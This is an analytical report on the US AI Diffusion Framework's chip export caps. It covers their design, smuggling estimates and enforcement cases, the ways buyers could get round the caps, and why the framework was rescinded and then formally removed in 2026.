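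Some requirements applied to the building. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An independent assessor had to certify compliance every year. Companies had until January 2026 to meet FedRAMP High and the rules on cybersecurity and staff vetting.

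The company also had to protect the chips in transit, check them on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. It had to install hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering, and have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Twice a year it had to report which chips it had at each site and what had happened to any that had failed or moved. BIS could inspect its records and facilities.

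Approved companies also could have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of China or other Tier 3 countries, and could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Tier 3 companies. Harithas expected the equipment rule to be costly for many Tier 2 companies, which had bought Chinese equipment because it was cheaper. No approved company could train one of the most advanced closed models outside Tier 1 without permission, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company from outside Tier 1.

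A buyer with an ordinary licence did not automatically have to meet these conditions, although BIS could attach conditions to the licence. A buyer placing a small order only had to sign the certification. BIS relied on the country cap to limit how many chips could be diverted through buyers it knew less about. Harithas described this approach as reducing the surplus of chips abroad instead of trying to police every place they might be.

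### An example with three buyers

Suppose a Tier 2 country has the standard cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents and has used none of it. Three buyers place orders in 2026. The government wants 30,000 H100s for a national cluster, a private university wants 1,000, and an American cloud company with universal validated end user status wants 60,000 for a new data centre.

| Buyer | H100s ordered | Route | Counted against the country cap | Other limit |
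|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 30,000 | Ordinary licence | 30,000 | None |
| Private university | 1,000 | Small-order exemption | 0 | About 1,700 for the year |
| American cloud company | 60,000 | Universal validated end user | 0 | 7% and 25% of the company's total |

The country receives 91,000 chips, but only 30,000 count against its cap. It could import another 20,000 under ordinary licences. The university could buy about 700 more chips that year without a licence.

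The cloud company must check its own limits before it orders. For 60,000 chips to be no more than 7% of its total, it must own at least about 857,000 worldwide, including the new ones. With a total of 800,000, it could put only 56,000 in this country. It must also have enough of its 25% allowance left after counting its data centres in other Tier 2 countries.

If the cloud company has no approved status, it needs an ordinary licence, and its chips count against the country's cap. The government's order has left room for only 20,000 chips, so an order for 60,000 would exceed the cap by 40,000. If the host government had given assurances and the cap had been fully doubled to 100,000, both orders would fit with 10,000 to spare.

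A local data-centre company that became a national validated end user could have up to 270,000 H100-equivalents in the country by the end of 2026, and the 20,000 left under the country cap would still be available to others.

### Rewards without matching penalties

Under the Framework, governments that cooperated could get larger caps and companies could get approved status. Admission to Tier 1 would have been a bigger reward, but BIS did not say how a country could apply.

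No provision automatically lowered a country's cap after misconduct. Suppose inspectors discovered that the government in the example had disabled the safeguards on its 30,000 chips. The country would still have had room for another 20,000, and BIS would still have started from a presumption of approval. Officials could have refused the next application anyway or changed the regulations, but either would have required a new decision, and the rules didn't specify in advance how large a cut the government should expect.

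The rules for approved companies, called validated end users (VEUs), came closer to a system of penalties. A company had to tell BIS if it failed to meet a requirement. Under the guidelines, a breach "may result in the revocation of VEU status on a national or global basis." BIS could also deny the company export licences or a chip allocation. It could therefore have punished a minor breach by revoking the company's status in one country, and a serious one by revoking it everywhere. But BIS did not match penalties to breaches, so a company that filed its inventory late faced the same list of possible consequences as one that smuggled chips to China. The guidelines also did not specify how long a penalty would last or how a company could regain approved status.

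Punishing a company in this way could have hurt the country where it operated. If the American cloud company lost its status after installing its 60,000 chips, it would need ordinary licences for any more and would have to compete for the 20,000 chips left under the country's cap. BIS did not explain whether the chips already installed would start to count toward the cap. If they did, the country's total would rise to 90,000, and BIS would refuse all further ordinary licences because of a foreign company's breach.

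A similar problem could arise if either government ended an arrangement between them. BIS could then revoke the status of every national validated end user in the partner country, including those that had followed all the rules. The country would presumably also lose its larger cap. If it had 80,000 chips under a cap of 100,000 and the cap then fell back to 50,000, the country would be 30,000 over the limit and its licensed imports would stop for a time.

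BIS could have made this loss more gradual, though it published no schedule for doing so. Because it could raise a cap by any amount up to 100%, it could have taken back a quarter of the increase for a first breach and half for a second. In the same example, losing a quarter of the increase would lower the cap from 100,000 chips to 87,500, and the country could still import 7,500 more.

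## How much would the country caps have limited, and what would have got around them?

Harithas estimated that the 50,000 H100s allowed under a standard country cap would have cost roughly $1.25 billion in early 2025. Most Tier 2 countries had no plans on that scale and would never have reached the cap. A single data-centre campus in Malaysia now has more than five times as much computing power as the cap would have allowed.

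### The cap in newer chips

Harithas calculated that the cap would allow about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, two of Nvidia's newer chips, and projected that it would allow only about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The country's permitted computing power stays the same because each newer chip does more, so his description of the cap as shrinking is true only of the number of chips.

The GB300 is a partial exception. 13,200 GB300s match 50,000 H100s only if each has a TPP of about 60,000, a rating the GB300 gets from its speed on 4-bit numbers. Developers use 4-bit numbers mostly to run finished models. Training usually needs at least 8 bits, so 13,200 GB300s would probably do less training work than 50,000 H100s.

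### A fixed cap and growing clusters

What does shrink is the cap's size compared with the largest clusters. If the cap equals a share s of the largest cluster today, and the largest cluster grows by a factor g each year, then after t years the share is

s ÷ g^t.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cap set at half the performance of today's largest cluster would equal 20% of the largest cluster's performance after one year and 8% after two.

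The actual decline was faster. When BIS published the Framework in January 2025, the cap was 50% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, which had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By late May 2026, it was less than 7% of the capacity of the largest, Meta's Prometheus site, which had about 760,000 according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits.

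BIS instead gave approved companies a rising ceiling, which kept up better with the largest data centres for a while. It was due to reach 100,000 in October 2025, about 13 months after the first data centre of that size, and 270,000 in October 2026, about 16 months after a data centre passed that level. But the final ceiling of 320,000, at the end of 2027, would have come more than two years after a data centre reached that size.

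A supplier could punish a country by freezing its cap while the others rose, as the United States could have done with China's limit on computers. If the other caps rose 2.5-fold a year, the frozen cap would be 60% lower than the others after one year and 84% lower after two. The freeze would do very little harm in the first months, which would leave time to correct a mistaken finding. However, it would not affect a country that was not going to use its cap.

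### Which countries the cap would have bound

Governments and companies usually give the size of data centres in megawatts when they announce them. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and a rack of its Blackwell chips draws up to about 130 kilowatts. The 13,200 GB300s under a country's cap would fill about 183 racks and draw up to about 24 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest AI data centre in November 2026, which Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic in Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts.

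Harithas expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data centres were due to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that designed for the best AI chips. The GB300s allowed under the cap would have filled less than 2% of that half. Approved companies could have filled more, but much of the demand came from companies that BIS would not have approved, so some of Malaysia's loss was the purpose of the rule. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. According to industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, about half of Malaysia's present 1,400 megawatts serves the Chinese market.

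India planned about 3,000 megawatts, but American cloud companies were behind a larger share of it, and their chips would not have counted against the cap. The Indian company Reliance, however, had announced a 3,000-megawatt campus, and even as an approved company it could have had only 320,000 H100-equivalents in India by the end of 2027. That is about 84,000 GB300s, which draw roughly 150 megawatts, or 5% of the campus's planned power.

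In the United Arab Emirates, the state-linked company G42 and its data-centre arm planned 406 megawatts in the near term and about 5,000 later across the Middle East. Google was considering 3,000 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. The cap was well below these plans, but the small-order exemption and the presumption of approval made some purchases easier for the Gulf states. Before the cap, exporters had needed a licence for any advanced chip sent to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia.

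Epoch AI's site estimates show how soon the cap would have mattered:

| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 in April 2026 | 5.6 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 in May 2026 | 1.7 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | 250,000 expected in December 2026 | 5 |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 470,000 expected in September 2027 | 9.4 |

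These multiples don't show how many chips BIS would have refused. As an American company, Oracle could have applied to build in Indonesia under its own percentage limits. The Stargate site belongs to G42, which would have needed approval as a national validated end user.

Few other Tier 2 countries had comparable plans. Only four had more than 1,000 megawatts of AI data centres planned, compared with nine of the 18 close allies. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries, including the allies. The cap would not have limited a country that wanted a few thousand chips for its universities and hospitals.

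### What a capped country could still do

If a country put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster and got 40% of their theoretical speed, which is realistic for a large training run, the cluster would do about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. It could train a model with 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in about six days. A training run of 10^26 operations, the level above which the Framework controlled the weights of closed models, would take about two months.

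Under the cap, a determined government could therefore still have reached models that were near the frontier in early 2025, but it could not have kept up as the frontier advanced. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre tracker, it projected that the largest training run two years later might use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If such a run took three months, a country with 50,000 H100-equivalents would need more than 12 years to repeat it. A country's capped chips would also rarely have been in one place, since several companies and agencies would have bought them.

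Running models is less demanding. In the earlier example of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, an H100 had enough computing power for about 295 simultaneous users. Memory and uneven demand would keep a real system well below that, but even at a twentieth of that number, 50,000 H100s could serve about 740,000 people at once. AI agents that work for hours without a person would use up this capacity much faster. But residents could also use models running in other countries, so the cap limited what a country could own and control more than what its people could use.

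### Estimates of smuggling

All of this assumes that chips stay where exporters say they are. The best-known estimates of smuggling are for China, which has faced far tighter limits than the Tier 2 caps.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied chip smuggling to China partly through advertisements, which dealers can post because selling controlled chips is legal inside China. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three online marketplaces. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. It multiplied a plausible number of dealers by plausible yearly sales to estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000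 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total diverted to China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure equals about 13 country caps, or a third of China's computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) describes.

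Epoch AI used two methods and combined the results. For the first, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations, discounted them for doubtful claims, and scaled up for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it counted dealers in China and their sales, as CNAS had done, and got about 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess was 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases include 150,000 chips that actually reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%.

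The estimates are also not fully independent of one another. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending the CNAS figure into 2025, and Epoch AI's second method reused several CNAS assumptions. Two cases make up about 89% of the alleged diversion total of 282,000, so that estimate would change a lot if either allegation proved badly wrong.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs records can also disagree for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone, and not every server contains AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government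 records and counted only chips that the documents named. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume.

### Prosecutions and seizures

The largest criminal case began in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged a founder of the California server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with smuggling Nvidia-powered servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to Mint, the indictment does not name the company, which said it was cooperating. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent the servers through an intermediary that could not have stored or used so many, but Epoch AI points out that they explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China.

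The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most seem to be newer models. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, The Tech Portal reported. Singapore's authorities investigated it in 2025, and the United States blacklisted several affiliated companies in November 2026, an administrative decision that does not prove a crime.

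Prosecutors have firmer evidence in smaller cases. A plea agreement involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October, in a shipment declared as electrical components. Officials suspect that one syndicate made five smuggling attempts. If each server held eight chips, the two seizures would come to about 800 chips, a very small part of the estimated trade.

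In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had made a GB300 rack found in a Shanghai data centre. It traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia, The Rakyat Post reported in *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had the necessary permits and a signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. By its account, the first sale was lawful and any breach came later.

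### Splitting orders

The Framework's small-order exemption would have offered another way round the caps. It allowed each buyer 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42 million at Harithas's price. Thirty buyers using their full allowance would have received 51,000 H100s in one year, as many as a whole country could get under the cap in three years. Ten buyers could have reached the same total by using their full allowance every year for three years.

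BIS tried to prevent this by making subsidiaries share their parent's allowance. The rule works for an honest company that publishes its ownership, but less well for 30 companies whose registered owners are acting for someone else, because the exporter would have to find the real owner. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may include ties to China.

Chinese dealers already trade in quantities that would have fitted under the exemption. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the Wall Street Journal found many sellers who had a few dozen a month. BIS would have received a notice of any shipment above about 200 H100s, so it could have looked for groups of new companies placing similar orders. A single GB300 rack, at about 270 H100-equivalents, would have required a notice. But a smuggler could have stayed below the threshold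 by buying smaller servers, and lowering it would have meant more paperwork for universities.

A large company could also have split its orders between countries without breaking any rules. If it wanted 150,000 H100s and had no approved status, it could have sought licences for 50,000 in each of three countries that were not using their caps. Uniform caps left a lot of unused allowance. The company would have had to pay for three sites and could not easily have trained one large model across them, but the separation would have mattered little for running models.

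### Stockpiling

Chips that arrived in the four months before exporters had to comply would not have counted against the cap, so a buyer that expected to reach it had a strong reason to get chips delivered before then.

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. If all of these had been AI servers costing $37,500 per chip (the late-2025 Chinese H200 server price used earlier), they would have contained about 50,000 chips, roughly as many in one month as the cap allowed in H100s for three years. This is an upper limit, since some were presumably ordinary computers. The rule probably caused only part of the rise, because Malaysia's data centres were expanding anyway and some buyers may have been smugglers.

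Companies can also stockpile rented computing power by signing long contracts. Reuters reported that in November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve space in overseas data centres before new American restrictions arrived.

Stockpiled chips soon fall behind newer ones. Harithas cites an estimate that AI hardware doubles in performance every 1.9 years, so a buyer that stockpiles two years' supply will, by the end of that period, have chips about half as good as those then on sale. Stockpiling therefore works well against a short cut in supply but poorly against a long one. A supplier with a published penalty ladder could count everything delivered after the suspected breach against the buyer's quota, so that rushing orders through during an investigation gains the buyer nothing.

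### Other suppliers

China's Huawei is the most obvious alternative to American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

The main constraint on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories make little of. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. About 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled Korean memory and memory smuggled in 2025, and another 750,000 use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

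Those percentages suggest that Huawei could not replace Nvidia worldwide, but it could still supply a lot of chips to one capped country. Nvidia is expected to make enough chips in 2026 to fill a country cap about every 19 hours, so even 4% of its output would be large next to a single cap. If Huawei exported a twentieth of its 2026 production to one Tier 2 country, that country would get 44,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as its cap allows.

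It would have to take those chips from Chinese customers, who are already short of them. Huawei's software is also less mature, and its best chip in 2026 has about half the computing power of an H100. The disadvantage is smaller for running models. Epoch AI calculated that, per dollar, the better version of the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300 offer about the same memory bandwidth, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power, assuming prices of $20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for the B300. A punished country could probably keep some AI services running on Huawei chips, but would have much more trouble training a large model.

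### Does partial supply reduce smuggling?

Selling a buyer some chips lawfully should reduce its need for smuggled ones. The nearest thing to a test of this is the American ban on H20 sales to China from April to July 2025. Before the ban, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China in the three months after the ban began, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

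The Financial Times had no matching figure for the previous three months, so its reporting does not show whether the ban increased smuggling. The much faster B200 had also just become available. Dealers said it was the chip buyers wanted most, and those buyers might not have settled for an H20. Epoch AI converts the newspaper's figure to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, well below the average of 120,000 a quarter in its own estimate for 2025, although the newspaper counted only the sales it could find. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the ban ended, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted.

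Partial supply may leave the buyer with more chips than total denial would, even if it reduces smuggling. Suppose a buyer wants 100,000 chips and smugglers can supply 30% of whatever it can't buy lawfully. Under total denial, it gets 30,000 chips, all smuggled. If the supplier sells it 50,000, smugglers bring in another 15,000 and the buyer has 65,000, more than twice as many as under total denial.

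In that example smuggling reduces the force of both penalties by 30%. If smugglers can instead move a fixed number of chips, say 20,000, the milder penalty loses more of its force. Total denial then deprives the buyer of 80,000 chips instead of 100,000, a reduction of one-fifth. Withholding half deprives the buyer of 30,000 instead of 50,000, a reduction of two-fifths. A supplier that relies on small cuts therefore needs better control of smuggling than one that relies on large cuts, unless a buyer that still gets most of its chips decides smuggling isn't worth the trouble.

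Lawful supply to third countries has the opposite effect, because it enlarges the stock that smugglers can draw on. The Shanghai rack, the Megaspeed chips and the Super Micro servers all allegedly started as sales to buyers outside China. A country cap could help here, because the chips missing from Megaspeed amount to more than twice the standard cap, and nobody could have diverted that many from one country's ordinary licences. Smugglers would have had to use several countries, many small orders or a dishonest approved company.

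A cap would also have given the host government a reason to look for smugglers. BIS planned to count the chips it had licensed, so a secretly diverted chip would still have counted against the country's allowance. But to catch smugglers, the government would have needed to know who had the chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he had asked the United States for a list of the importers.

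## Why was the framework abandoned?

The Biden administration published the Framework five days before leaving office and gave exporters 120 days to comply. Opponents therefore had four months to persuade a new administration that had not helped write the rule. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments, so most of the public argument came after the rule was law.

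### Objections from companies

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, attacked the Framework on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released it. He complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and argued that the rule would restrict technology found in ordinary gaming PCs without making the United States safer. The gaming PC claim was exaggerated, because BIS had exempted gaming cards except for buyers in or from arms-embargoed countries.

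The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, objected mainly to the process. Its president, John Neuffer, said the government was rushing out a very large change days before a presidential transition, without meaningful advice from industry. He also warned that American companies would lose important markets to competitors.

Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, had criticised a draft a week earlier, claiming that it would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to China. That figure is hard to believe because, according to industry data that Harithas used, more than 75% of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and its Tier 1 allies, where the Framework set no country cap. But Oracle had reason to worry about the percentage limits on approved companies. Its site in Batam, Indonesia,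 had about 84,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026, and Oracle would have needed 1.2 million worldwide to keep that site within the 7% limit.

Microsoft's position was more mixed. In January its president, Brad Smith, said the company could meet the security standards. In February he asked the Trump administration to keep those standards but drop the numerical caps. He argued that customers in Tier 2 countries were already worried about getting enough American chips and might turn to China.

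In April, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They argued that it would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or technology of their own, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The companies all stood to lose sales, so their forecasts deserve somewhat less weight. Huawei could not have replaced American suppliers on a large scale in 2025. The companies' argument was stronger as a long-term warning, because a government that expects Washington to limit its supply has a reason to pay for an alternative, even if it is worse for several years.

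### Objections from governments

The Framework split the European Union's 27 members across tiers, with ten in Tier 1, sixteen in Tier 2 and Cyprus in Tier 3, although goods normally move between members without customs checks. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič issued a joint statement of concern on 13 January. They argued that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and said they looked forward to working with the next US administration.

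Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, publicly objected to the framework, and the Swiss government raised it with Washington. India pursued its interests through a wider negotiation. In February, President Trump and Prime Minister Modi agreed to prepare a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. A cap of 50,000 H100s on ordinary licences would have been awkward to combine with that plan.

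Some of the resentment was about status. Harithas argued that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. The distinction mattered even if, as defenders of the Framework could point out, few Tier 2 countries wanted enough chips to reach the cap. He expected Tier 2 governments to try to move up to Tier 1 first, but thought some might eventually build a modest AI industry together, independent of the United States and China.

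Harithas also thought the controls on model weights would encourage open models, where Chinese companies were already strong. The Framework exempted weights that anyone could download, so a developer in a Tier 2 country could avoid the controls by publishing its model.

### The supporters' case

Some AI developers and national security specialists supported the rule. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* notes that several prominent American technology companies criticised it, while other AI companies publicly backed it.

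Anthropic was the best known of the backers. In its comment to the Commerce Department at the end of April 2025, it argued that American control of advanced chips was a lead worth protecting and that smuggling was eroding it. It wanted three changes:

- Tier 2 countries with secure data centres and measures against smuggling should be able to obtain more chips through agreements with the US government.
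- BIS should lower the limit on orders that needed no licence, because smugglers could keep their purchases below it.
- BIS should have more money for enforcement.

The first change would have made the Framework more generous to cooperative countries, and the second would have made it stricter for everyone in Tier 2. Together they would have tied a country's supply more closely to its conduct. Nvidia responded by mocking Anthropic's examples of smuggling, which included chips packed with live lobsters. Later prosecutions and seizures support Anthropic's claim that smuggling was a serious problem, though they don't show that a lower limit would have stopped much of it. Anthropic had a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese developers who need the same chips.

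Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research institute RAND, examined whether export controls could create an AI ecosystem led by the United States. The hope was that foreign companies would want American chips enough to accept American security standards. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for tighter chip controls in a newspaper article he wrote with Anthropic's chief executive in early January. But someone can want tighter controls on China without wanting a cap on Poland, so the Framework's aims had broader support than its caps.

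### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The Commerce Department began promising a change about a week before the announcement, according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The department called the Framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said a much simpler rule would replace it.

On 13 May, two days before compliance was due, BIS announced that it was rescinding the Framework. BIS gave three reasons in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025): the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officers not to apply the rule.

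BIS abandoned the framework on 13 May, before the public comment period ended on 16 May. BIS received 67 comments by the end of that period (BIS, 2025). It could have read some of them before it acted, but it could not have considered them all. The comments were probably not decisive, because companies and governments had other ways to reach the administration.

The announcement also coincided with President Trump's visit to the Middle East. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the leaders of several American companies were using the trip to seek AI investments abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in Tier 2, planned data centres far larger than the standard cap would have allowed.

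BIS did not relax its policy towards China that day. It issued three guidance documents, which Baker McKenzie summarises. One warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US export rules, so anyone who bought, sold or used them might also be breaking those rules. BIS made an exception for companies that obtained a chip only to test or take apart. The document addressed the worry about Chinese substitutes by making them legally risky. Another document warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could require a licence if the supplier knew that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS added that it might blacklist a foreign company for such training even if the company had broken no rule. The third document listed signs of diversion, such as a customer whose delivery address was a law office.

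### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

An agency normally has to issue a new rule to cancel an old one. BIS had only announced that it would issue one, so the Framework's text stayed in the export regulations. The announcement was also ambiguous. According to the web page, the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission, but according to the PDF, it had "initiated" one.

Baker McKenzie's lawyers thought that, in practice, the narrower licence requirements from before January 2025 applied again. On this reading, neither the Framework's new restrictions nor its new exemptions applied. Under the Framework, a university in the United Arab Emirates could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but under the older rules its supplier would need one again.

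Exporters who relied on this reading still took a legal risk. If a company shipped 5,000 H100s to an unapproved buyer in Switzerland in June 2025 without a licence, it would have complied with the older rules but violated the Framework's text. BIS had said it would not enforce that text, but Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case. A president who took office in January 2029 would still have more than a year to act against the exporter. The export rules also prohibit dealing in goods that someone knows were exported unlawfully, so the buyer and the firms maintaining the chips might face some risk too. Prosecution seems unlikely, and the exporter could argue that it had relied on the government's public statement, but companies could not rule out being prosecuted.

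The gap may also have weakened controls that the new administration wanted to keep. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank, argued that ending enforcement had partly suspended the controls on sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said in guidance that such sales needed a licence, but that companies could keep using chips they had already bought. FDD took this as a sign that American firms had made illicit sales, though it might equally mean that some companies had understood the suspended text differently. Morrison Foerster also found it unclear which parts of the Framework that only repeated earlier BIS guidance remained valid.

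### The accountability office's decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the May announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. An agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject the rule.

The Commerce Department replied that it had merely begun the rescission process and told the public how it would use its enforcement powers. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, GAO agreed that the rescission was not yet final, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But GAO rejected the department's description of the order not to enforce. It found that the order was final, because it applied to every exporter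 and the department had identified no process for reconsidering it.

An agency can usually decide which offences to pursue without asking Congress. GAO distinguished this case from the Department of Education's one-year delay of penalties for missed student loan payments. During that delay, borrowers still owed the money and interest continued to accrue, whereas the Commerce Department had acted as though exporters no longer had any duties under the Framework. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it harder to describe the order as an internal matter.

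The decision did not bring the Framework back. GAO cannot compel an agency to enforce a rule, and BIS continued not to enforce this one. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, which the Senate has treated in other cases as starting the period for a vote. A resolution rejecting the non-enforcement policy would have needed the signature of the president whose administration had adopted the policy, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Even if the resolution had passed into law, officials could have declined to bring individual cases.

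### The formal rescission

On 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing the rescission, BIS removed most of the Framework's text in a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The rule ended the controls on model weights and several exemptions. BIS kept a few provisions, including the exemption for manufacturers that build chips into other products. BIS stated in the rule that the Framework had never been enforced, as The Vanguard USA reports.

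The timing of the new rule seems to have had little to do with the Framework, which BIS (2026) did not mention when announcing the rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. The scandal concerned an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips.

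Disagreement inside the government may explain some of the delay. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this unusual wording as evidence that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### Which objections mattered?

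Some objections applied to any cap on friendly countries, some to BIS's design of this one, and some to its timing. BIS's published reasons are useful evidence, but a new government has an incentive to describe its predecessor's policy as badly made, whatever its own motives.

Arguments against caps of any kind probably had some influence. Microsoft asked for the caps to be removed, and the senators' warning about Chinese substitutes applied to any limit that made American chips scarce. Yet the Trump administration rationed chips in other settings. In January 2026 it limited shipments of each chip model to China to half the American total, and its November rule set a threshold for Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. These actions suggest that it objected more to capping friendly countries than to numerical limits in general.

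There is direct evidence that two of the complaints about design played a part, because BIS named both the burden on companies and the second-tier status of partner countries. But BIS could have reduced both problems without abandoning the Framework, by simplifying the applications and moving countries such as Poland and Switzerland to Tier 1. The promised simple replacement also did not appear for eighteen months. When a new rule arrived in November, its threshold of 12 million TPP was less than half the Framework's annual allowance for small orders, though the two limits measure different things. WilmerHale expected more companies to reach the new threshold, which suggests that reducing paperwork was not the administration's main aim. The complaint that the caps were fixed while chips and clusters improved has the least support as a cause. BIS did not mention it in May 2025, and it could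 have raised the caps at an annual review.

The change of government is the best-supported explanation. Kessler said that the administration rejected "the Biden Administration's attempt to impose its own ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". It would also have been easier to drop the Framework before 15 May than after companies had spent money on compliance. But the change of government cannot be the whole explanation, because the new administration kept the 2023 limits on chips for China and tightened them in April 2025.

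The Framework was unusual in restricting countries with which the new administration wanted to make deals. A uniform cap leaves a president little to offer, because every country already knows what it will get. If each large sale needs a separate decision, the president can offer chips in exchange for investment or other concessions. Jenner & Block mentioned leverage in trade negotiations as one possible use of new chip restrictions, and the Gulf visit is consistent with that. This evidence is circumstantial, since no official gave bargaining as a reason. The most likely explanation is that the election made it possible to abandon the Framework, the administration wanted to do so in order to bargain with individual countries, and the unpopular tiers and paperwork made the decision easy to defend.

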